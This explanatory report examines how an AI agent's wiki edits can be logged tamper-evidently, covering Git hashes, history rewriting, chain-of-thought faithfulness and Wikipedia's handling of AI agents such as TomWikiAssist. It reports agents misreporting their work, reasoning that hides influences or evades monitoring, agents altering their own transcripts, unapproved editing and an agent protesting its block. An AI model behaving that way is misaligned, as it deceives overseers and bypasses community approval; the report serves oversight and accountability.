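According to Git's documentation, most of a repository consists of objects and references. A blob object holds the contents of one file, a tree lists the files in a folder, and a commit describes one saved version of all the files. A reference, such as a branch, is a name that points to a commit.

Git stores each object under a hash of its contents. The tutorial chapter *Secrets Revealed* demonstrates this with a file that contains only the word "sweet". Git adds a header before the text (the word "blob", the length in bytes and a zero byte) and hashes both with SHA-1. The hash begins with aa823728 on every computer, whatever the file is called.

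If the volunteer commits each log record separately, the commit that adds the approval record would contain the following, with invented hashes shortened to eight characters.

| Part of the commit | Value | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5b0e91c4 | The files, including the log, as they now stand |
| Parent | 7d02fa68 | The commit before this one |
| Author and date | Volunteer, 2 October 2026, 09:14 | Who wrote the change, and when |
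| Committer and date | Volunteer, 2 October 2026, 09:14 | Who created the commit, and when |
| Message | "Add approval record" | Free text |

Git hashes all of this together to get the commit's identifier, and the next commit includes that identifier as its parent. The commits therefore form a hash chain, in which changing the log changes the hashes of the file, the tree, this commit and every later commit. A commit that merges two branches has two parents, and its hash covers the history of both.

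No hash covers the branch itself. It is a pointer, and the owner can move it to a different commit at any time.

### The move from SHA-1 to SHA-256

As of early December 2026, Git still uses SHA-1 by default. Git's documentation lists four attacks on SHA-1 from 2015 to 2020. The most relevant to a log is Shambles (2020), which would let the log's keeper prepare two versions of a record with the same hash. The attack takes about 2^63 operations, or roughly two and a half hours at 10^15 operations per second. Git has protections against the known attacks, but its developers expect more.

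Git 3.0 will make SHA-256 the default for new repositories. Git's developers have scheduled the release for spring 2027, according to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026). GitLab has accepted SHA-256 repositories for about a year, while GitHub has announced a private beta. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, reports that a preview of version 2.98, the third-last release before 3.0, was out by 2 December. The developers have no plan to withdraw the SHA-1 format, so existing repositories can keep using it.

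Git's change of hash function has limited importance for an agent's log, because a volunteer who can point the branch at a different commit can replace a record without finding a collision. The strength of the hash matters once somebody else holds it, and the volunteer can give the wiki's editors a SHA-256 hash of the log entry itself, whichever function Git uses.

### Rewritten history and invented dates

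Since Git 2.56, the command `git history drop` can remove a commit. GitLab explains that Git then rebuilds the later commits on top of the one before the removed commit and moves the affected branches to the new versions. The volunteer could remove the approval record this way and then force-push, which replaces the host's branch even though the new history doesn't contain the old one. An editor who first downloaded the repository after that would find a consistent history with no approval record.

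Signed commits would not reveal the change. Nesbitt notes that in the 2.98 preview, `git history` signs the commits it rewrites if the owner has signing switched on, so the shortened history would have valid signatures throughout.

Rewriting commit history isn't suspicious in itself, either. GitLab's *What’s new in Git 2.54.0?* (2026) describes polishing it for easier review as common practice among developers. The log should therefore have its own repository, separate from any code, where almost the only honest reason for a forced push would be to remove something that should never have been public.

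The dates are no more reliable. Git takes both dates in a commit from the clock of the computer that creates it, unless the person committing enters other dates. The volunteer could write an approval in November and date it 2 October.

Evidence of the time has to come from someone other than the volunteer. If an editor downloaded the repository on 3 October, the records in that copy existed by then. The host also logs when each push reached its servers. Git keeps a "reflog" of the commits a branch has pointed to, but it stays on the machine where it was written, so the editors' copies don't include the host's reflog, and the volunteer can delete his own.

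GitHub is building a more durable record of pushes. Nesbitt's *This Week in Source Control* of 11 November describes Rubicon, a storage design that keeps references in a replicated log and requires several servers to agree to each update. It is meant to handle many simultaneous pushes and is in a limited private preview. If GitHub retained that log and let outsiders consult it, editors could see when the volunteer moved the branch, though they would have to trust GitHub.

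### What an hourly push leaves open

The volunteer can change a record without rewriting any public history until it leaves his machine. Suppose the agent makes 40 edits an hour and logs three records for each (the fetch, the approval and the save).

| When the volunteer pushes | Longest time a record stays open to change | Records open just before a push |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 60 minutes | 120 |
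| Every 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 |
| After every edit | 90 seconds | 3 |

The agent changed the bridge date at 09:14. With pushes on the hour, the approval record can be changed for about 45 minutes before it is published. If an editor complains at 09:40, the volunteer has 20 minutes to replace "none" with his own name. Only the false version would then be published, and there would be no forced push to reveal the change.

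### Prompts, sessions and the XBR policy

Some developers already publish part of this record with their code. The simplest way is to paste the prompt into the commit message, which the commit's hash covers. A reader then learns what the developer says he asked for, but not what the agent did in response.

Other developers store whole sessions. SpecStory exports conversations with coding agents and saves them as dated text files in a folder of the repository. Another tool, Entire, automatically records prompts, responses and tool calls from agents such as Claude Code and Copilot once a developer enables it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found 14,789 SpecStory sessions in 1,441 public repositories and added 5,785 Entire sessions from another 198. The figure on inaccurate self-reports quoted earlier comes from these 20,574 sessions, so published sessions have already let outsiders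 check agents' claims against their actions.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which describes the Entire collection, gives a larger count of almost 18,000 sessions in more than 700 repositories. Neither study shows how often developers keep such records, because both started from repositories that publish them. Everyone in the Entire collection had also opted in, and *SWE-chat* warns that these early adopters may not be typical.

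Researchers have published sessions too. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 code contributions by agents, comes with the raw transcript of every agent session behind its results, including the prompts, the tool calls in order and the model's reasoning. To save space, the transcripts give only the size of each tool result. A reader can recover what the review agents saw by repeating their calls on the same version of the code, then check the results against the recorded sizes.

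This works because the code is fixed at a known commit. It would not work for the bridge, because the local-history page can change. A page that gives 1887 is as long as one that gives 1889, so the volunteer's log would need a hash of the page.

XBR, one of a family of open-source projects related to the messaging protocol WAMP, has a formal *AI Policy* that includes rules on disclosing AI assistance, an audit log of AI-assisted work and an archived conversation with Copilot. A related project, txaio, publishes the log's format in its *AI-Assisted Work Audit Log*. Each entry gives the date, the assistant, the scope of the work, the files changed and the state of human review. An assistant that writes an entry must mark the review as pending and must never approve its own work. The project keeps entries indefinitely. txaio's copy contains a blank form and a sample entry but no record of actual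 work, so it is evidence of what the maintainers meant to record but not of how regularly they record it.

In the conversation archived in txaio's *AI Audit Process Review* (2025), the maintainer wanted to publish Copilot's review of his policy and asked how readers would know he hadn't altered it while copying. Copilot suggested committing the text to the repository as an "immutable, timestamped, and public record". That was wrong, since the maintainer could replace the commit and choose its date.

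Copilot also suggested registering a hash of the text with a timestamping service. This would expose later changes, but the maintainer had asked about changes made before publication. Only a copy from Copilot's own service could rule those out. The published file isn't such a copy, because Copilot wrote it out at the maintainer's request, then produced another version when he noticed that links were missing.

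The same conversation is in *AI_AUDIT_PROCESS_REVIEW.md*, a file from AutobahnPython, another project in the family. Debian, a Linux distribution, has a copy of that file in its source archive. If the maintainer rewrote his version, a reader could compare it with Debian's.

### Leaks, volume and selective publication

A session transcript can contain anything the agent read, so one command that displays a settings file can put a password into it. GitHub detects a new secret, such as a password or an access key, in public code about every two seconds, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026). GitHub's filter blocks about 30 per cent of these secrets before they enter a repository's history and finds the rest after exposure. Owners who revoke a secret by hand take about 40 days on average, and roughly one in five exposed secrets stays valid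 for more than 90 days.

These figures cover all public code. GitHub found no clear trend in the share of pushes that contain secrets between mid-2024 and mid-2026, but the number of such pushes grew 2.59-fold because people and agents pushed more. Publishing transcripts would probably raise the share too, because transcripts include the output of every command the agent ran, which code seldom does.

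The outside copies that stop the volunteer from removing an inconvenient record also stop him from withdrawing a leaked one. He can cancel a leaked password, but not someone's home address or medical history. Publishing short entries with a few chosen fields is therefore safer, with the instruction and the tool results kept private and only their salted hashes made public.

Short entries also make a large volume of activity easier to review. The sessions in *SWE-chat* average about 110 tool calls, which a reviewer would have to search to answer a question about one approval. Busy organisations have far more to review. Nesbitt's *This Week in Source Control* of 28 October reports that Anthropic's main code repository received about 2,500 merges a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September.

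Anthropic replaced Git for that repository with its own system, which downloads only the files each user's machine needs. An ordinary Git download includes the whole history, so every user has a copy that could reveal a later rewrite of that history. If public hosts adopted similar designs to cope with agents, people would have to make full copies deliberately.

Selective publication is harder to deal with. The volunteer could run the agent on the bridge article three times and commit only the run that looks careful, or publish his logs for a month and stop when the agent begins to make mistakes. Nothing in the repository would show that a run was missing. Editors need each edit to link to its log entry, so that they can spot edits that have no entry.

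### A minimal scheme for the bridge edit

The volunteer can provide that link with four steps.

1. Before the edit, the harness writes an entry in canonical form. It also commits the entry on the volunteer's machine.
2. The harness saves the article with the entry's SHA-256 hash in the edit summary.
3. It pushes the commit to the public repository immediately afterwards.
4. Someone other than the volunteer regularly downloads the repository and keeps every version.

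The entry could look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

`{"approver":"none","article":"Mill Bridge","id":"3f0c8a52","new":"1889","old":"1887","prev":"4be19c07","source":"local-history page","source_hash":"c7715e0b"}`

The edit summary would read "opening date corrected per local-history source; log entry", followed by the hash. It has to include all 64 characters of the hash. Git users often shorten a hash to seven characters, but those have only about 268 million possible values. The volunteer could vary the `id` field, test a million versions a second, and find a false entry with the same seven characters in about four and a half minutes.

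The log entry has to come before the edit because the edit summary includes the entry's hash. The entry therefore can't include the article's new revision number, which the wiki hasn't assigned yet. The harness can record that number, and whether the edit succeeded, in a later entry.

| Part | What the volunteer might try | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Entry written before the edit | Claim afterwards that the log had no place for an approval | The entry has an approver field, and it contains "none" |
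| Hash in the edit summary | Change "none" to his own name, or write a new entry and backdate it | The new text has a different hash, and the wiki's server recorded the original hash and the time |
| Prompt push | Wait for a complaint before deciding whether to disclose the entry | The entry is public within seconds, and an editor can see at once if it is missing |
| Outside copy | Drop the entry with a forced push, or delete the repository | The other person still has the entry, and it matches the hash on the wiki |

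Because the `prev` field chains the entries, each edit summary also protects all earlier entries, including those for searches and failed edits that left no trace on the wiki. At 40 edits an hour, the volunteer would have at most 90 seconds to change an entry unnoticed, even if he pushed the log only once an hour. Entries after the last edit of a run are protected only by the push and the outside copy.

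The outside copy can partly serve as a witness, but the person who keeps it needs to set it to refuse forced updates and report them. By default, Git accepts forced updates when it downloads changes, so an automatic copy would follow the volunteer's rewritten branch, and Git would eventually delete the old commits.

The scheme requires little work from the volunteer, and a program could check the hashes for the wiki. But the scheme covers only edits that include a hash, so edits from a second account with blank summaries would look like any other newcomer's.

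## Can an action be tied to its reasoning and sources?

The published log entry for the bridge edit lists the local-history page as the source, but it does not include the agent's reason for choosing that page's date, 1889, over the county archive page's date, 1887. A reviewer looking for the reason may find up to three texts in the full record, each of which is evidence of something different.

| Text | When the model writes it | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
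|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Before the action, as working | The steps that the model wrote out on the way to the action | Influences that the model never wrote down |
| Rationale | Before the action, as part of the tool call | What the model claimed before it knew the result | Whether the claim had any effect on the action |
| Later explanation | After the action, often at the end of the run | How the model describes the run from what is still in its context | Whether the reason existed when the agent acted |

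The first of these, the reasoning, is often missing. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* examined 5,851 sessions from the SWE-chat collection, and only 670 (11.5 per cent) contained any separate reasoning text. The median passage was 40 characters long, which suggests the tools had saved summaries of the reasoning. A reviewer will therefore often have to rely on the other two.

### Requiring a reason before the action

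A harness can require an agent to give a reason before it acts. In one open-source agent design, the command-line tool requires the command, the kind of act and the reason. The model picks the kind from a list of seven, which has separate entries for gathering information, changing something, testing a belief and confirming finished work. The harness rejects the call if the kind is missing or the reason is shorter than 20 characters. For a test, the reason must also state the belief and what would refute it. A rejected command never runs, and the model receives an error message that it must deal with before it can continue. The harness saves each accepted call in a journal with its reason and result.

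For the bridge edit, the model might have to write "the local-history page gives 1889, and the article gives 1887 without a source" before the harness would save the article. If the log entry included this text, the hash in the edit summary would cover it too.

The test of quality is shallow, since "Correct the date now." has 21 characters and would pass the length check. Comparing the declared kind of act with the command is more useful. If a call is declared as information gathering but its command deletes a file, a program can detect the contradiction without understanding the task.

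A rationale can also expose a mistake that the commands would not. In one run of this design, a weaker model wrote in the journal that the customer count should be four, although its instructions implied seven. The error was visible there before the final check failed.

However, a reason can come before an action without causing it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that do not determine the outcome. The model might settle on 1889 as soon as the date appears in its search results, and then write a reason that fits.

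### Explanations written afterwards

In *Plans They Abandon*, the average final report referred to only 9.4 per cent of the actions in its session's log. Some omission is inevitable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. But another model, given only the report and asked which types of action the agent had taken, recovered about a fifth of the log.

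The study then tested whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. For each session it calculated a "repair" index:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

R, P and L are the sequences of action types in the report, the plan and the log. |R| is the length of R, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read two pages and then edit the article, but reads only one before editing. It still reports reading both pages and making the edit. Then R and P are both (read, read, write), L is (read, write), and Rep = 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

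The index had a median of exactly zero across 2,327 sessions, so reports did not generally favour the plan. It rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55, but part of this rise follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and the index cannot be positive. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it looks. The sequences also use only six types of action, so the index does not show whether a report's particular claims are true. The omission figures seem the better reason not to rely on an explanation the agent gives afterwards.

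### Does the reasoning show what drove the answer?

The usual way to test a chain of thought is to plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in a 2025 study, summarised in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and, where a hint had influenced the answer, checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so greater length is not a sign of fuller disclosure. In a further experiment, training increased the models' use of hints that earned them reward, but they mentioned those hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

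Both models are old by the standards of late 2026. Young ran a similar test on 12 newer and older open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints. For any given question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

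The type of hint also mattered.

| Hint | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert supposedly believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

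The second row is the closest to the bridge edit. If the volunteer's instruction included the remark "I'm fairly sure it opened in 1889", that remark might influence which of the two pages the agent chose, even if its reasoning mentioned only the pages. A reviewer would need to see both the instruction and the reasoning to suspect this.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests three causes: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Within Young's study, Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3 per cent under one way of judging the texts and 98.9 per cent under another. The results are good evidence that models often leave out influences, but they do not measure how far to trust any particular model.

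Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts, but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but much of it may simply reflect the prompt, which told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer has little room for reasons. Either way, a log that keeps only short rationales would lose information that the chain of thought contained.

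*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that checking whether reasoning mentions the hint is a misleading test, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it and a model can mention a hint that had no influence. If the volunteer's remark led the agent to look harder for 1889, and it found a page that gave 1889, reasoning that cited only the page would be incomplete but not made up.

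Models also produce unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions such as a model answering "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". The paper's own method found other kinds of cases, including some where the model left out so much that a reader could not have predicted the action from the chain of thought, even though the model gave no false reason.

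Other experiments test whether the reasoning affects the action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of situations that differed in whether a certain file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between the two versions. The small models it tested tended to act on the reasoning they were given. In a harder set of pairs, the file's lock status had changed once since it was first mentioned. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 pairs when it was locked and in 4 when it was unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar effect in simple grid-based games. It transplanted the start of the reasoning from one decision to another and forced the model to act, and the action followed the transplanted text.

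These results are compatible with the studies of hints, because a chain of thought can determine the action and still omit what led the model to write that reasoning. For the bridge edit, the reasoning may show fairly well how the agent got from "the page gives 1889" to changing the article, but explain little about why it gave that page more weight than the archive's.

The reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall. It also concludes that auditors need methods that do not depend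 on the chain of thought.

### What a doubtful rationale is still good for

Even if the edit summary, "opening date corrected per local-history source", does not reflect what drove the edit, it implies that the agent read the page before editing and that the page gave 1889. A reviewer can check both claims against the log and a copy of the page without knowing how the model works internally. If the log shows no fetch of the page before the edit, either the summary is false or the log is incomplete.

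A contradiction can be informative even when every entry is genuine. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play simulated poker and separated the step from reasoning to a stated decision from the step from that decision to the action. Across three models, the action contradicted an explicit decision line in only 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of decisions. This is not very surprising, because the model wrote both in the same response.

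The format of the record made a large difference. When a program tried to infer the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent rate of contradiction was 22 to 26 per cent for the two models with usable text. The program had often mistaken an option the model discarded for its decision. A log should therefore have a separate field for the decision.

The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify the bet, the rule it would apply, and its decision. In one hand it estimated 0.42 and needed 0.167. Its rule was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05, but it only matched the bet. Errors of this kind made up 218 of the 653 wrong decisions that Wang could analyse, and all but one were too cautious. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically reduced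 the error rate from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. The stated reasons did not explain these decisions, but comparing the two exposed a consistent bias towards caution.

The same approach works on a larger scale. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compared 435 reports with the records of the sessions behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24 per cent). In another of the study's cases, an agent reported that its fix was "already on that PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), but the project had merged the pull request over an hour before the fix existed. Most such claims overstate what real work achieved, and few describe work that never happened.

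The researchers also built a program that looks for unfaithful claims. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, using their own annotations as the standard of correctness. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model without the program's detailed instructions caught 60 per cent, and 79 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

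This use of a rationale has two limits. A vague reason such as "improved accuracy" commits the agent to almost nothing. A specific reason can be true and still omit inconvenient evidence, as the edit summary does by not mentioning the county archive. An operator can reduce the second problem by adding a mandatory field, like the approver field, for other dates found. If the model enters "none" after fetching the archive's page, it has made a false statement that a reviewer can check.

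### Binding the edit to the page that the agent read

Sources are easier to check than reasons because they exist outside the model. But a citation usually gives only a page's address. The harness can preserve the page as the agent read it by recording five things, shown here with invented values and a shortened hash.

| Item | Entry for the bridge edit | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
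| Address | The full address of the local-history page, after any redirects | Find the page as it is now |
| Time of access | 2 October 2026, 09:13:52 | Confirm that the fetch came before the edit at 09:14:31 |
| Archived copy | One copy saved by the harness, another at an outside web archive | Read the page as it was then |
| Content hash of the harness's copy | c7715e0b | Confirm that a copy produced later is the one in the log |
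| Supporting passage | "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1889." | Compare the source with the edit |

The harness first fetches the page, saves it and computes the hash. The model then selects the passage, and the harness checks that it occurs word for word in the saved copy. If it does not, the harness can refuse the edit, which would stop an invented quotation before it reached the wiki. The harness writes the log entry and saves the article only after this check.

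Suppose the owner of the history site changes 1889 to 1887 in December. A wiki editor then follows the citation and finds that the source contradicts the article. If she has only the page's address, she might reasonably conclude that the agent made up the date.

With the full record, she can hash the current page. The result is 30fa91d2 instead of c7715e0b, so the page has changed, though not necessarily the date, since a new advertisement would also change the hash. She then asks the volunteer for the saved copy, confirms that its hash is c7715e0b, and finds the passage with 1889. The agent reported its source correctly, and the source changed later. She still has to decide which date is right, but she has no reason to distrust the agent's other edits.

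Different combinations point to different explanations.

| Date on the page now | Date in the saved copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 | The citation still holds |
| 1887 | 1889 | The page changed after the edit |
| 1887 | 1887 | The agent misread the page or invented the date |
| 1889 | 1887 | The agent was wrong at the time, and the site may since have copied the date from the wiki |
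| Page gone | 1889 | The citation can point to the archived copy instead |

The fourth case would be almost impossible to detect without a saved copy. An editor who followed the link would find the same date in the source, but that date might have come from the article.

The hash does not show that the saved copy is genuine. The volunteer could write a fake page that gives 1889, log its hash and later present the page as the source. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated similarly altered parts of their own transcripts. An outside archive protects against this if it fetches the page itself at about the time of the edit, because the volunteer does not control the archive's copy.

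The two copies may well have different hashes even when both are genuine, because many sites vary their advertisements, dates or layout from one visit to the next. So reviewers should compare the passage in the two copies and use the hash only to identify the harness's copy. Some sites block archives or require a subscription. For those, the reviewer may have only the volunteer's copy, unless the site issues signed receipts of the kind Figuera proposes.

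### Does the source support the text?

A harness computes the hash from the page alone, so the hash would be c7715e0b whether the agent changed the article to 1889 or to 1789. Hashing the page and the claim together would prove that the agent had paired them, but not that the page supports the claim.

Suppose the passage were "The toll house beside the bridge opened in 1889." The page exists, the saved copy is genuine and contains the passage word for word, and the hash matches. The edit is still wrong because the date is for a different building, but the hash preserves the evidence of the mistake.

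Similar mistakes are common in AI systems' answers about news. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), a press release from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), describes a study led by the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. In 31 per cent, they found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

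The overall sourcing figure combines very different rates for individual products. The full report by the EBU and BBC gives a rate of 72 per cent for Gemini and less than 25 per cent for each of the others. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three must have averaged about 17 per cent to produce the overall figure.

The 31 per cent also combines failures that call for different checks. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists invented sources or links separately from inaccurate or unverifiable claims about sources. A harness can catch an invented link by trying to fetch the page, but this check misses a real page that does not support the claim. The 31 per cent figure does not show how common each failure was.

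The study is also an imperfect guide to the volunteer's agent. It covered the free versions of the assistants, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, and those versions date from 2025. It tested answers to questions about news, whereas the volunteer's agent changes one date and must quote a passage from a page it has fetched. The quoting requirement should prevent many invented citations, but it would do less to stop the agent from quoting a passage about the wrong building.

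An operator could ask a second model to judge whether the passage supports the edit, but the evidence on such judges is mixed. In *Plans They Abandon*, a model judged whether agents' logs supported 99 of their claims. It accepted 67 per cent, and a person who read the same logs accepted 36 per cent. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance. The detector of unfaithful work reports did much better. However, it used a newer model and detailed instructions, and the 99 claims were among those that simpler matching rules had failed to settle. Both studies compared claims with records of an agent's work, so a judge of cited pages would need its own test.

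A person can make the comparison for a single date in seconds if the log shows the passage beside the edit. The saved copy proves that the agent had a source for 1889, but not that the passage is right about the bridge. The county archive gives 1887, and choosing between the two dates takes someone who knows how reliable each source is.

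## How do wikis and software projects review AI contributions?

On a wiki, the reviewer is usually another volunteer, who sees the edit after it is public. A software project normally reviews a change before accepting it. Both keep a good record of the change and the discussion about it, but very little about how the contributor produced it.

### What the receiving site keeps

Each Wikipedia article has a page history and a talk page where editors argue about its content. Each account also has a talk page, where editors leave questions and warnings. In Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), a spokesperson for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, points out that anyone can read these histories and discussions, and that volunteers, not the Foundation, set the editorial rules.

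In a software project, the equivalent is the pull request, which brings together the changed lines, the contributor's description, automatic test results and reviewers' comments, often on a single line of code. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, then merges the change or closes the request. Git keeps a merged change in its history, but the discussion usually stays with the host, such as GitHub.

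### Approval for bots

On Wikipedia, a bot is a program that edits automatically. Its operator describes the task in a public request and waits for approval from the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced editors. The group usually allows a short trial first, so that anyone can inspect the results. One approved bot's user page lists its operator (the editor Taavi) and its tasks, links to its approvals, and includes a statement that its source code is public and a request that administrators block it if it malfunctions.

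Approval thus covers a particular task by a particular operator, and editors infer the quality of later edits from a sample. If a trial of 50 edits contains no mistakes, the bot could still have an error rate of 6 per cent, since a bot with that rate would make no mistakes in about one such trial in twenty. A trial may be good enough for a conventional script, which treats every page alike. It is weaker evidence about an agent's later edits, because a new model, a changed prompt or a different topic can alter how the agent edits.

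The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) states that Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves. The volunteer's agent would presumably need approval, even though it changes only dates. Nobody had sought approval for the edits that the Foundation attributes to OpenAI's agents.

### The rule of March 2026

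Wikipedia's rules on machine-written text are much newer than its rules on bots. Willison (2025) quotes a guideline of 24 November 2025 against using large language models to generate new articles from scratch. English Wikipedia's editors adopted a broader guideline on 20 March 2026. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who explained that reports about machine-written text were overwhelming people. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) says more than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* gives the vote as 40 to 2.

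Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may have a model refine their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content, and they may use models for translation under separate rules. Other language editions decide for themselves. The German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February, by a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

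The guideline is hard to apply to the bridge edit. A model chose the new date, so the edit arguably contains generated content, but nobody could tell from "1889" alone that a model wrote it. Editing without bot approval would be the clearer breach.

Longer texts offer more signs of AI authorship, though none is conclusive. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* cites Lebleu, a volunteer who helped found WikiProject AI Cleanup, which finds and removes machine-written material. Using the detection software Pangram, she estimated that about 20 per cent of new articles and drafts were AI-generated in late 2025, and 15 or 16 per cent in early 2026. She calls these figures a conservative lower bound and says the fall could mean that the new rules work or that AI text is getting harder to detect.

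Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing cites research in which heavy users of language models recognised AI-generated articles correctly about 90 per cent of the time. It concludes that such a person who tags ten pages as AI-generated has probably made one false accusation. That would be true if about half of all pages were AI-generated. If only 20 per cent were, and accuracy was the same for both kinds of page, a reviewer of 100 pages would correctly tag 18 of the 20 AI-generated pages and wrongly tag 8 of the 80 human-written ones, so nearly a third of her accusations would be false.

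The guideline allows for this by requiring more evidence than style before editors impose sanctions. It recommends checking whether the text complies with the core content policies and looking at the editor's other recent edits. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a similar Wikipedia rule for deleting some new pages without discussion. The rule covers generated pages with faults that any reasonable human review would have removed, such as non-existent references or remarks addressed to the chatbot's user. Editors can't see whether a person reviewed the page, so they infer it from what is on the page.

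### TomWikiAssist

TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March 2026, before the broader rule existed. The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, gives the fullest account in *TomWikiAssist*. The agent edited articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones, including "Long Bets", which the newsletter considered competent enough to pass a casual review but not an expert's. Editors initially accepted some of the changes, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. On 6 March, volunteers who patrol new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it.

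The account soon replied that it was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, and it added the same disclosure to its user page. An editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. An administrator, Chaotic Enby, blocked the account because it lacked bot approval, so the block did not depend on whether the articles were accurate.

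Less than a week later, the administrator asked on the account's talk page what the agent had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still write there, and the agent answered at length, naming its alleged operator. An editor posted the string again, this time without effect. The agent responded with a section on "conduct concerns", complaining that the editor had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots. It also complained that the string amounted to harassment and that questions about its operator's identity were an attack on a private individual. Since the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, it asked an uninvolved editor to consider filing one. Administrators then revoked its access to the talk page.

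The agent also had a blog under the name tom-assistant. In one post, *The Interrogation* (tom-assistant, 2026), it accepted the block as fair but objected that editors had asked about its operator and barely mentioned its edits. It stressed that the edits "cited verifiable sources".

The evidence for that claim comes mostly from the agent. In an earlier post, *Being Flagged*, tom-assistant (2026) described confirming the details of papers in public databases, which can show that a paper exists but not that it supports the sentence citing it. The agent acknowledged errors in years and citation templates, and said that an editor had found faulty citations in the article on Constitutional AI and that it corrected them the same day. It also said that SecretSpectre, the patroller who issued the warning, had not checked the citations. The Wikipedian reports no independent check of them either.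 It therefore remains unclear how well the articles' sources supported the text.

### What the public commits added

The string had worked once and then failed. According to The Wikipedian, the editor the agent had complained about searched commits on GitHub to find out why, and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Wikipedia's own records contained no such evidence.

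The commits have the same weaknesses as any self-published history, and they do not prove that the agent was running that version of the code. They are stronger as evidence against the operator, because he had no obvious reason to publish a misleading change that would make him look evasive.

Comparing the agent's statements with other accounts reveals more gaps. In the blog's public repository, *Tom's Blog*, tom-assistant describes a rule under which each post waits 24 to 48 hours and the operator reviews it before publication.

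| Matter | The agent's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How long it had been editing | "For weeks", in a post that Gizmodo quotes | The Wikipedian puts its first edits in the first week of March and the flag on 6 March |
| The harness | NanoClaw, according to tom-assistant | OpenClaw, according to The Wikipedian |
| The string of characters | It does not affect the agent's responses | The agent fell silent the first time, and the operator apparently changed the code afterwards |
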